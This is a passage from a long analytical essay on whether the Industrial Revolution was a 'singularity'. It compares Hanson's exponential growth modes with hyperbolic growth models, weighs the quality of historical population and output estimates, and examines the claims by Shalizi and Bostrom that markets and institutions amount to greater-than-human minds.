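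Andrey Korotayev, who studies mathematical patterns in world history, thinks simple formulas describe the accelerating growth of complexity over billions of years surprisingly well. But he expects the pace to stop rising near the date at which the formulas give a singularity, and then gradually fall. The milestones up to now would look much the same on his view as on Kurzweil's, so they can't show whether the Industrial Revolution was a step towards something greater, which depends on what happens next.

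## Defining a singularity by economic growth

The charts that Kurzweil and Modis drew measure only the time between events, so they can't show how much the Industrial Revolution mattered. Economic growth is a better measure, because historians can estimate how fast the world's output rose before and after the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson uses growth to define a singularity in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He writes that the Industrial Revolution was clearly "an event worthy of the name 'singularity'", though he grants that nobody understands well how or why it arose.

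Hanson describes history as a few long periods of steady growth with quick changes between them. His critics answer that growth may instead have been speeding up along a single curve for thousands of years, with no quick change. If so, the Industrial Revolution was not a separate economic event, however much it changed people's lives.

### A switch between growth modes

Hanson's growth modes are long periods in which the economy grows exponentially, doubling at a roughly fixed interval. A singularity is a switch to a much faster mode, and the switch takes much less time than the economy took to double in the old mode.

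Hanson uses economic historian Bradford DeLong of Berkeley's estimates of world output over the last 7,000 years. In these estimates, output doubled about every 900 years until a few centuries ago, when the doubling time began to fall towards 15 years. Nobody has output figures for the hunter-gatherer era, so Hanson uses population instead. It rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans in roughly two million years.

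| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.7% | about 60 times |

Dividing 250,000 by 900 gives 278 rather than Hanson's 250 because he rounded the hunting figure up. Population growth from 10,000 to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years, which brings the speed-up close to 250.

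Over a seventy-year lifetime, the world economy would grow by 5 or 6 percent at the farming rate and 25-fold at the industrial rate.

The Industrial Revolution easily meets the condition about speed, but it barely meets the condition that the switch take "much less" time than the previous economy's doubling time. Hanson writes that the switch to farming took a few millennia, which is one or two percent of the hunting economy's doubling time. The switch to industry took a few centuries. If that means three, it took a third of the farming economy's doubling time.

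Hanson's own statistical work makes the switch look slower still. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he first wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000, he combines an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is a plain sum. The switch is sharper when a is larger and very slow when a is near zero. In the best fit to world output, a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. On this fit, the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, and its contribution overtakes that of the farming mode only in 2020. The observed 15-year doubling time reflects a blend of growth in the two modes. If the switch had only reached its halfway point by 2020, it could last for most of the 900 years that Hanson's criterion allows.

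Hanson set a harder test in an earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), which describes a singularity as "a period of extremely rapid growth". In a technical appendix, he requires consumption per head to grow much faster than the rate at which people discount the future, that is, value a benefit less because they must wait for it. He puts that rate at about 3 percent a year. By his rough estimates, consumption per head grew at 0.8 percent a year in 1825 and 2 percent in 1995. The Industrial Revolution therefore fails the 1998 test, and it passes the 2008 test only because that test compares growth with earlier growth.

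The newer, relative test is more useful for history, because any fixed threshold that separates singularities from ordinary growth today would exclude everything before about 1800, including the adoption of farming. But the relative test is only as reliable as its estimate of the older growth rate, and these estimates become less reliable the further back they go.

### Why fire, writing and computers fail

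Hanson's test excludes nearly every famous invention. He says fire, writing, computers and plastics each appeared within a growth mode and did not change its growth rate.

Hanson attributes the steadiness of economic growth to diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement in one of them improves the tractor only slightly. The power of a personal computer for its price doubled every couple of years, yet people who used one for letters and spreadsheets noticed little difference between successive models. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so Hanson expects it to improve the most smoothly. According to figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison, world growth was relatively steady between 1950 and 2003, even as computers spread through offices and homes. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer as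 a point like any other, but by Hanson's test it had not changed the growth mode by 2008, unlike the Industrial Revolution.

Similarly, writing appeared when most people already lived by farming, and by DeLong's estimates output kept doubling about every 900 years.

The evidence about fire is much poorer. Hanson's paper has only three population estimates for the whole hunting era: about 10,000 two million years ago, about half a million around 750,000 BC, and one for the eve of farming. These are too few to show whether the growth rate changed when people learned to control fire.

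Two of the three figures are also doubtful. The economist David Roodman examined them for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The earliest comes from genetic evidence and counts only the ancestors of people alive today, not everyone alive at the time. The figure of half a million comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, who multiplied the inhabited area by a population density. Roodman repeated the multiplication and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily supposed the paper contained an error. The corrected figure is higher than the 4 million usually given for 10,000 BC. So the steady growth of the hunting era and the 250-fold jump to farming are both partly guesswork.

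Hanson counts between two and four past singularities. He is fairly confident about two of them, farming and industry. He suggests that an era of brain growth came before hunting, and perhaps an era in which the universe itself grew came before that, which would make five eras and four switches. During the era of brain growth, the largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years, some 16 times in all. Hanson calls these earlier cases very speculative. They also involve comparing different kinds of growth, such as growth in brain size and growth in the economy.

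### A forecast measured in weeks

Hanson uses the past switches to estimate what another would be like. He writes that if growth again became 60 to 250 times as fast, the economy would double in a week to a month. But dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 60 gives about 91 days, and dividing it by 250 gives about 22 days, so his own figures give a range of three weeks to three months.

He probably started from the 6.3-year doubling time in his paper. Dividing that by 60 and by 250 gives about 38 and 9 days, close to a month and a week. The essay mentions only the 15-year figure, so its readers could not have known this.

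The forecast also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to an email list, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The revised paper contains two models that fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but lead to very different forecasts.

| Basis of the forecast | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Email of June 1998 | one month to four years |
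| 2000 revision, plain sum of four exponentials | about 18 days to four years |
| 2000 revision, three modes with adjustable switches | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Essay of 2008 | a week to a month |
| 15 years divided by 250 and by 60 | 22 to 91 days |

The two models differ mainly in how they describe the Industrial Revolution. In the sum of four exponentials, it has two steps. A mode with a doubling time of 58 years becomes the largest around 1730, and one with a doubling time of 15 years overtakes it around 1903. The first step speeds up growth by a factor of about 15 and the second by a factor of about four, so neither is close to a factor of 60. Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret and suspected that it only served to let the model describe a slow transition. He preferred the three-mode model, in which the Industrial Revolution is a single switch.

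Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth in the 20th century, when world output grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, while the model Hanson preferred predicted 22-fold. The more accurate model splits the Industrial Revolution in two and allows a next doubling time of as much as four years.

Hanson estimates the date of the next switch by counting doublings. The hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming replaced it, the farming economy seven times, and the industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, so on that pattern another switch was already overdue. If he used the 16 doublings of brain size instead, he would expect it by around 2075. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it will be dead before it can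 be proved wrong. The objection is fair, but two or three switches are too few to support a much more precise date. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000) writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

### Growth that speeds up by itself

The rival description needs no modes or switches. Let y be the size of the economy and t the time in years, and suppose that

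dy/dt = a × y^(1+b),

where a and b are positive constants. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of a × y^b. If b were zero, the growth rate would be constant and growth would be exponential. With b above zero, a larger economy grows by a larger percentage, and this is hyperbolic growth.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by y^(1+b) and integrate, starting from a size of y0 at time zero. The result is

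y^(−b) = y0^(−b) − a × b × t.

The left-hand side falls by the same amount every year. As it approaches zero, y grows without limit, and it reaches infinity at the time

T = y0^(−b) / (a × b) = 1 / (b × g0),

where g0 = a × y0^b is the growth rate at the start. The date therefore depends only on b and the growth rate at the start.

Suppose that b is 1 and the economy starts out growing at 0.1 percent a year. It reaches infinity after 1,000 years. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125. By year 900, the economy is ten times its original size and grows at 1 percent a year. By year 980, it is fifty times its original size and grows at 5 percent. A historian writing in that year would see many centuries of near stagnation followed by a takeoff, and might look for the invention that caused it. But the same rule held throughout, and no special event set off the takeoff.

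In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, Nielsen (2015) fitted hyperbolic curves to historical economic figures for the world and its regions and found no takeoff from stagnation to growth.

Researchers can test the idea by plotting the economy's doubling time against its size. This graph uses no reference date, so it avoids the flaw in Kurzweil's chart, where the line leads to whatever date the ages are counted from. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution looks almost perfectly on trend on such a graph, though the organisation describes its analysis as very crude.

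### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerned population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They began from a weakness of the exponential model. If two towns each grow by 1 percent a year, together they also grow by 1 percent, so it makes no difference whether their people ever meet. But people copy one another's inventions, and a larger population has more inventions to copy. The authors therefore let the growth rate depend on the number of people and fitted the resulting curve to estimates for the previous two thousand years. Their formula was

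population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of almost exactly 1, and the denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026. Roodman thinks the date was probably chosen informally and the rest of the formula then fitted to it.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
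| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The 2019 blog post *1960*, reprinted on Slate Star Codex Abridged, dates the break to 1961, the year after the paper appeared. The table shows that the population stayed above the formula's prediction for another thirty years. The growth rate diverged from the formula earlier. It peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent, while under the formula it would have kept rising. By United Nations figures that Roodman cites, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. As people became richer, they had fewer children and used the extra income to educate them for longer.

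Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when more output stopped leading to more people in the leading economies. The growth rate should then have stopped rising, and the foundation finds that it has been roughly constant since about 1900.

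Output may therefore have followed a hyperbola for thousands of years and then fallen below it. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) makes this case for the world economy, whose doubling times had formed a nearly straight line that pointed to the early 21st century. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution was part of the old trend, and only the slowdown after it needs a special explanation.

### Three attempts to fit the curve

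The economist Michael Kremer modeled the loop mathematically in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also assumed that extra food soon leads to extra people, as Malthus had argued, so population keeps pace with technology. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1.

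Kremer then assembled population estimates back to one million BC and compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. Using the data up to 1960, he estimated b at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. That is somewhat higher than his theory predicts and well above zero, the value for exponential growth.

Kremer's second test compared separate regions instead of relying on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted, the rising sea cut several populations off from one another for about ten thousand years. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have ended up with the best technology and the densest population. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03, and the people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. A contributor to *Phase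 transitions and AGI*, an online discussion, prefers Kremer's theory to a sequence of growth modes partly because it allows this kind of test. The ranking fits the theory well, but there are only a handful of regions, and they differed in climate and in domesticable plants and animals as well as in size.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette extended the approach to the economy in *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001). They fitted curves that reach infinity at a finite date, some with added oscillations, to population, world output and stock-market indices. The fits gave a common date of 2052, plus or minus ten years. Johansen and Sornette read this as the approximate time of a change to a new regime, not as a moment when anything would become infinite. They took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a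 sign that the transition had begun. Roodman complains that papers of this kind don't describe their methods precisely and seem not to produce standard errors, so it is hard to know what the ten-year margin means.

Roodman's own paper is the most careful of these attempts. Roodman built random shocks into the growth equation at every instant, so that each one affects everything that follows. Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors, but output doesn't return to the curve after a shock. For example, an epidemic that kills a third of the population also removes the inventions those people would have made, which slows growth for centuries. With shocks included in the equation, Roodman calculated the probability of every possible level of output at each later date.

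He estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from figures for world output since 10,000 BC. Any value above zero leads to infinite output, but at 0.55 growth accelerates less sharply than in Kremer's case, because each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the last instead of 50 percent. In projections starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, and the probability of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69.

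Roodman thinks his result may point to the possibility of much faster growth, most plausibly through AI, or of a collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He also uses the result to question the usual assumption that steady growth is normal. When every input to the economy depends on output, his equations almost never produce constant growth. Economists get constant growth from such models only by assuming that something outside the economy grows at a constant rate.

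But Roodman's curve fits the recent past badly. Without the shocks, an economy with a b of 0.55 that is 28 years from infinite output should be growing at 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing less than 4 percent a year. Income per head in the United States has grown at an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with little change in the rate. Roodman suggests that two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure from a much longer trend, but those centuries cover nearly all of the period with good data.

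Roodman's model also gives some support to the view that the Industrial Revolution was a separate event. He reports that when he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output as high as that of 1820 had a probability of about one in ten. That is only mildly surprising, but the model seems to include too much randomness. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, whereas only a fifth should fall there if the model's shocks were the right size. With less randomness, the growth of the 18th century would be harder to explain as luck.

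### How much anyone knows about early growth

Everyone in this debate relies on the same few estimates of how many people lived in the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel traced these estimates to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

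The figures for output are no more reliable. DeLong obtained his by assuming that the relation between income and population growth in the 19th and early 20th centuries also held in prehistory. Roodman set income at 400 dollars a head for 10,000 BC and earlier, so his output figures for those dates are just population estimates multiplied by a constant. His rough guide to the uncertainty, taken from a database for climate researchers, is plus or minus 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

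Errors of this size can reverse the conclusion. The standard figures are about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500, so growth was speeding up long before the Industrial Revolution. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, or 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth was slowing down.

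Garfinkel also examined archaeologists' newer estimates, which are based partly on radiocarbon dates, and found that the best-supported ones conflicted at least weakly with hyperbolic growth. He concluded that the growth rate certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. A one-off change fits the evidence at least as well.

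Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a long comment on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the early data might be too poor to use. But discarding them removes evidence against a smooth curve as well as evidence for it, so he thought people should return to whichever description was more plausible to begin with. He favored continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers (at most three for a hyperbola, compared with eight for Hanson's models). He added that the growth rate clearly rose continuously after 1500, where the data are best, and that three successive exponentials fit this period terribly.

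Hanson can partly answer this, because his paper compares both descriptions with the same data. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent, against less than 2 percent for his models, and it reaches infinity in 2004. Five extra parameters would improve almost any fit, but a fivefold reduction in the error over 54 data points is large. Some of the reduction comes from the recent slowdown, because an exponential mode can represent steady growth after 1950 and a hyperbola can't. Someone who thinks that the world followed a hyperbola until the feedback loop broke would therefore also expect Hanson's models to fit better.

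Garfinkel's criticism also applies to Hanson. If we don't know how fast the economy grew before 1500, we can't tell whether it grew steadily, so Hanson's farming mode, with its fixed doubling time of 900 years, is as doubtful as hyperbolic growth. The 60-fold speed-up still holds as a comparison of averages, because output certainly grew very slowly over those millennia as a whole. But an average over thousands of years can't show whether growth was already speeding up.

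### British output before and after 1760

A sudden jump in growth should be easiest to find in Britain, which industrialised first and has far better records than the world as a whole. Economic historians used to think they had found one. In *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output grew by about 3 percent a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later showed that such figures gave too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy, and their revised estimates, published in 1992, are much lower.

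| Period | Growth of British output per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7% | 99 years |
| 1760–1780 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 1780–1801 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 1801–1831 | 1.9% | 37 years |

These figures show no turning point in 1760. Growth was slightly slower in the twenty years after 1760 than in the sixty years before, and by 1831 it was less than three times as fast. Much of the increase came from a growing population. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later reconstructed British output back to 1270, and their figures imply that output per head rose by only about 0.2 percent a year in the first half of the 18th century, 0.4 percent in the second half, and 0.7 percent in the first half of the 19th.

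In 1700, before Britain had any cotton mills, its economy was also growing about nine times as fast as Hanson's farming mode. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2017), Crafts and Terence Mills found that British output per head had no upward trend until the 1660s. Growth then sped up twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found a similar pattern in productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. He argues that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for fixed amounts across many countries and periods. Total output also grows when there are more workers and machines, so productivity accounts for only part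 of its growth. But if these findings are right, they count against a smooth curve, because the yearly amount rose in steps, and against exponential modes, because growth between the steps was additive.

Hanson's account is compatible with gradual change in Britain, because a sudden beginning may not show up in total growth. Suppose a new sector makes up 1 percent of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while the rest doubles every 900 years. Total growth is then about 0.1 percent a year. It rises to about 0.5 percent when the new sector reaches 10 percent of the economy, and to about 2.4 percent when it reaches half. Total growth speeds up smoothly for a century, although each sector grows at a constant rate. Hanson suggests that the new sector might have been science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took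 about a century to double.

In this example, the new sector would go from 1 percent of the economy to 99 percent in about 200 years. The real transition was slower, so Hanson needed either an extra mode or an adjustable switch to describe it. His 1998 table, which combines population growth with growth per head, gives total growth of 0.4 percent a year in 1750, 1.3 percent in 1825, 2.2 percent in 1905 and 3.4 percent in 1995. These figures show no obvious jump, but they are only a rough guide because the first covers two countries and the last more than a hundred.

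These estimates are consistent with Hanson's claim that the switch took a few centuries, but they show that his event was longer than the one historians call the Industrial Revolution. It began in the 17th century or earlier and lasted until at least the middle of the 20th. In the eighty years after 1760, the period of Watt's engines and the first cotton mills, British growth less than tripled. A 60-fold speed-up appears only if one compares average growth in the farming era with the growth of the world economy after 1950.

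### One event, several, or none

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says no one disputes that the modern period is much shorter than the earlier ones and has dramatically faster growth. People disagree about what happened between the earlier periods and the modern one, and the answer determines whether the Industrial Revolution was an event at all.

If the economy moves between growth modes, the Industrial Revolution was a singularity by Hanson's criterion, and so was the adoption of farming. Something specific must have made each faster mode possible, and something else might do so again. AI Impacts points out that new technologies could then sometimes change growth throughout the world economy by themselves.

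If economic growth followed a continuous curve, the Industrial Revolution was the period when growth became fast enough to notice within a lifetime, rather than a separate event. The steam engine was one of many inventions that a large population was bound to produce eventually. Farming would not count as a singularity either, for the same reason. The only singularity left would be the mathematical one at the end of the curve, and if the feedback loop between output and population broke around 1880, the world is no longer heading toward it.

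Garfinkel's one-off transition is the reading that best supports calling the Industrial Revolution unique. The Industrial Revolution would then be a real break with the past, but a single example would provide no pattern from which to forecast another.

Christiano accepts a jump more readily for farming than for industry. Farmed and foraged food are separate quantities, so the growth rate could change abruptly when farmers began to outnumber foragers. He knows of no equally simple account of the last ten thousand years. People have proposed many causes for the Industrial Revolution, and the more causes it had, the more it looks like ordinary progress in many areas. This and the British figures make a sudden switch the least convincing description of what happened after 1760, although the data before 1500 are too poor to show that the smooth curve is right.

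Vinge could accept any of these accounts and keep his own definition, because he defines a singularity by its cause, greater-than-human intelligence, rather than by its effect on growth. He wrote in 1993 that progress will be much more rapid when such intelligence drives it, but other causes could also produce rapid progress. Hanson, for example, expects the next jump in growth to come from machines that can do most human mental work, and he writes that they need only do it as well as people do. Copies of ordinary human minds, cheap enough to run by the billion, could make the economy double every month. Hanson would call that a singularity, but Vinge would not unless a greater-than-human mind came with it.

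The Singularity, by Vinge's definition, could also occur without faster economic growth. A superhuman machine might stay confined to a laboratory for years, leaving output on trend, or it might wreck the economy, causing output to collapse. A reader made a related point to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, doubting that anyone could use figures for human output to predict what Vinge called the end of the human era.

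## Markets and bureaucracies: the case that the singularity is behind us

Shalizi (2010) says in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and says it was over by the end of 1918. He presents this lightly, calling it a "semi-crank pet notion" at the top of a short blog post. He lists six things that people expect of a singularity and marks each one "Check", but unlike Hanson, he measures nothing.

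Most of the list describes social upheaval, but one item concerns markets and bureaucracies, which Shalizi regards as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. If such systems are minds greater than a human's, the Industrial Revolution might qualify as a singularity even by Vinge's definition.

### The six checks

Shalizi begins with technology that grows exponentially but that even geniuses can't forecast over the long term. He gives no dated examples, but there are plenty from the period. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that British coal consumption would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961 if it kept growing by 3.5 percent a year. He expected Britain's growth to stop because no mines could supply that much. Consumption in 1961 was below 200 million tons, and the average Briton was about three times as rich as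 in Jevons's day, partly thanks to oil, which he had thought too scarce to replace coal. Shalizi claims that the period therefore meets both Kurzweil's condition of exponential growth and Vinge's early claim that nobody can see past the singularity. But Kurzweil's condition requires growth that people can extrapolate, and Macaulay's forecast for 1930 shows that some people managed to extrapolate it.

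The next test is a disorienting change in ecology, mentality and social organization. Manchester grew from about 75,000 people in 1801 to about 300,000 in 1851, and factories used bells to train workers to keep to the clock. Soot blackened the trees around the city so much that by 1895 about 98 percent of the local peppered moths were dark, a form collectors had first recorded there in 1848. Kurzweil's condition that human life be irreversibly transformed requires this kind of change, and the Industrial Revolution easily meets it.

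Shalizi also claims that the Industrial Revolution brought the "annihilation of the age-old constraints of space and time". In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. From 1866, a telegraph cable carried messages across the ocean in minutes. This comes closest to meeting Kurzweil's condition that change be rapid, though goods and passengers still needed more than a week to cross.

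The obvious example of the fusion of people and machines is Henry Ford's moving assembly line of 1913, which cut the labour needed to assemble a car's chassis from about twelve and a half hours to about an hour and a half. Workers stood in one place and repeated one motion at the speed of the line. Shalizi writes that people embraced the fusion, and some did. Around 1910, for instance, the Italian poet F. T. Marinetti looked forward to a new kind of man who would merge with his engines. But this fusion resembles Kurzweil's merger in name only, because Kurzweil expects machines to enlarge people's minds, and work on Ford's line required little thought.

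The most important check for Vinge's definition is the creation of markets and bureaucracies that process information on a vast scale. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) take an example from the historian William Cronon. Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few standard grades so distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. Trade grew, but grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise its grade. Farmers felt that the owners were robbing them but found it hard to explain how. Governments built similar systems. For the 1890 census, American clerks punched a card for each of about 63 million people and counted the cards with electrical machines.

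The last item on Shalizi's checklist is the "implacable drive" of markets and bureaucracies to expand. He chooses the word "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human. In 1853, an American squadron with two steam warships entered Edo Bay to demand that Japan open its ports. Within twenty years, Japan had foreign trade, a railway, a conscript army and a national land tax payable in money. This expansion only slightly resembles the runaway that Vinge predicts, in which each new mind is more capable than the last, because markets and bureaucracies mainly spread to new places.

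The historical examples are therefore strong evidence of upheaval but offer little evidence that humans merged with machines. They meet Vinge's definition only if something in the nineteenth century counts as a mind greater than a human one.

### Whether a market can be a mind

The best reason to call a market intelligent is that it uses knowledge no single person has. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, explains this with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody could learn everything a complex economy depends on, and much of it is know-how that people can't easily put into words. Prices make learning it unnecessary. A manufacturer of car batteries needs to know what lithium costs but not how anyone mines it. If a mine floods, the price rises and battery makers use less lithium, even if they never hear about the flood and no one works out how the economy should adjust.

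Some researchers treat organizations as intelligent beings. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, thinks the risk from a singularity is very small but that people already share the planet with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. They conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

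Experiments give this view modest support. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys studies that compare groups with individuals. In one from 1932, groups of four solved logical puzzles much more often than people working alone, perhaps because members caught one another's mistakes. But in a 1952 experiment using twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. The studies suggest that a group usually outperforms one person, but they fall well short of showing that a large enough group becomes a different kind of mind.

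Vinge's own writing allows for this argument. One of his routes to the Singularity is a computer network that, together with its users, becomes a superhuman intelligence, so he doesn't require a greater mind to be a single brain or machine. A nineteenth-century commodity market also consisted of people connected by wires. In his 2005 conference talk, Vinge called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

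However, the word "already" counts against the argument, because Vinge still placed the Singularity in the future and so can't have thought that humanity's collective wisdom satisfied his definition. He made the remark while recommending that as many people as possible benefit from intelligence amplification. In the same talk, he imagined the internet attaining "unquestioned life and intelligence", whereas people dispute whether markets are intelligent.

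Shalizi himself writes that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". Farrell agrees that none of them is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf, and thinks that people who describe markets as giant reasoning machines are mistaken. Shalizi has thus replaced Vinge's condition with a weaker one, since a system can process information on an inhuman scale without being a mind. His list can show that much of what people associate with a singularity has happened before, but not that Vinge's Singularity has happened, unless markets are in fact intelligent.

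### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people at nearly everything, including original scientific work, sound judgement and dealing with others. It needn't be conscious and could consist of many parts, so a company wouldn't be ruled out just because it is made up of people. Bostrom still excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do many things worse than one person can, such as holding a real-time conversation.

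Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms every existing system across many general domains. No present organization can qualify, because the definition compares it with systems that exist now. But Bostrom grants that today's civilization might approach superintelligence by the standard of the Stone Age. In engineering, chemistry and medicine, the Britain of 1900 likewise vastly outperformed every system that existed in 1700. By the standard of 1700, then, the Industrial Revolution has a fair claim to have produced a collective superintelligence.

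It still wouldn't meet Vinge's definition, because he compares the new mind with a human being, and the collective systems of 1900 were better than a human only at some things. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a corporation can do a huge amount of work if it can divide the work into human-sized pieces, such as the parts of a smartphone. But it can't write an operating system in a minute, however many people it hires, and ten thousand average physicists probably wouldn't have invented general relativity. The last example is a little unfair to groups, since Einstein relied on mathematics that others had developed, but one person did have to see how to use it.

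Corporations also make mistakes that ordinary people can see. A commenter on the AI Impacts page notes that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had long known he was doing a bad job. Financial markets are harder to outguess, but nobody knows how to get one to design a nuclear power plant. So a market, like a pocket calculator, is superhuman at one task, while Vinge's stricter wordings require a being that surpasses people in every way they can be smart and creative.

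*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) questions using a single person as the standard and asks why AI researchers don't aim for the collective intelligence of groups or whole societies. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 already uses a collective standard, and a new way of organizing people could hardly produce the billionfold gain he expects.

Institutions, if they do count as greater minds, are much older than the steam engine. If the Sumerian grain accounts were more intelligent than the scribe, the first such mind appeared in Mesopotamia thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. China had a large bureaucracy for some two thousand years before Britain had a cotton mill. Farrell says the new development was that local markets, where people had mostly traded and everyone knew everyone else, merged into one impersonal system, while states across the world copied one another's rules and categories.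 This was a large change, but one of scale. It would make the Industrial Revolution the biggest advance in collective intelligence up to that time, but not the first appearance of a greater-than-human mind.

### Inventing a way to invent

Vinge also expects greater minds to create still greater ones, and something similar happened in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the century's greatest invention was "the invention of the method of invention".

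Patents and industrial research laboratories were the two parts of the method. A patent gave an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing a description that others could build on. After Britain made patents much cheaper in 1852, the number granted rose from about 450 a year to about 2,000, though some of the increase must have come from inventions that would previously have gone unpatented. German dye companies hired university-trained chemists to search for new compounds in their laboratories, and the chemical company BASF began selling synthetic indigo in 1897, after about seventeen years of work. Profits paid for more chemists, and some results were themselves tools for research, such as the improved X-ray tube that William Coolidge developed at General Electric's laboratory in 1913.

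This process improved its own power to invent, but mainly by adding people, and each new chemist took more than twenty years to raise and educate. Bloom and colleagues later found that research needs ever more people to keep up the same pace, which suggests that methods didn't improve faster than the problems got harder.

The strongest objection to treating the process as a runaway is that every step still went through a human mind at human speed. Vinge argues that people overtook natural selection because they can ask "what if" in their heads. A laboratory brings together more heads, but none of them works any faster. Extra heads help less than one might expect, because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose that a fraction s of a project consists of such steps and that n people share the rest equally. They finish

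1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one person. If s is a tenth, ten people finish about 5 times as fast and a hundred about 9 times as fast, but even a million can't reach 10. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would speed up the thinking in every step.

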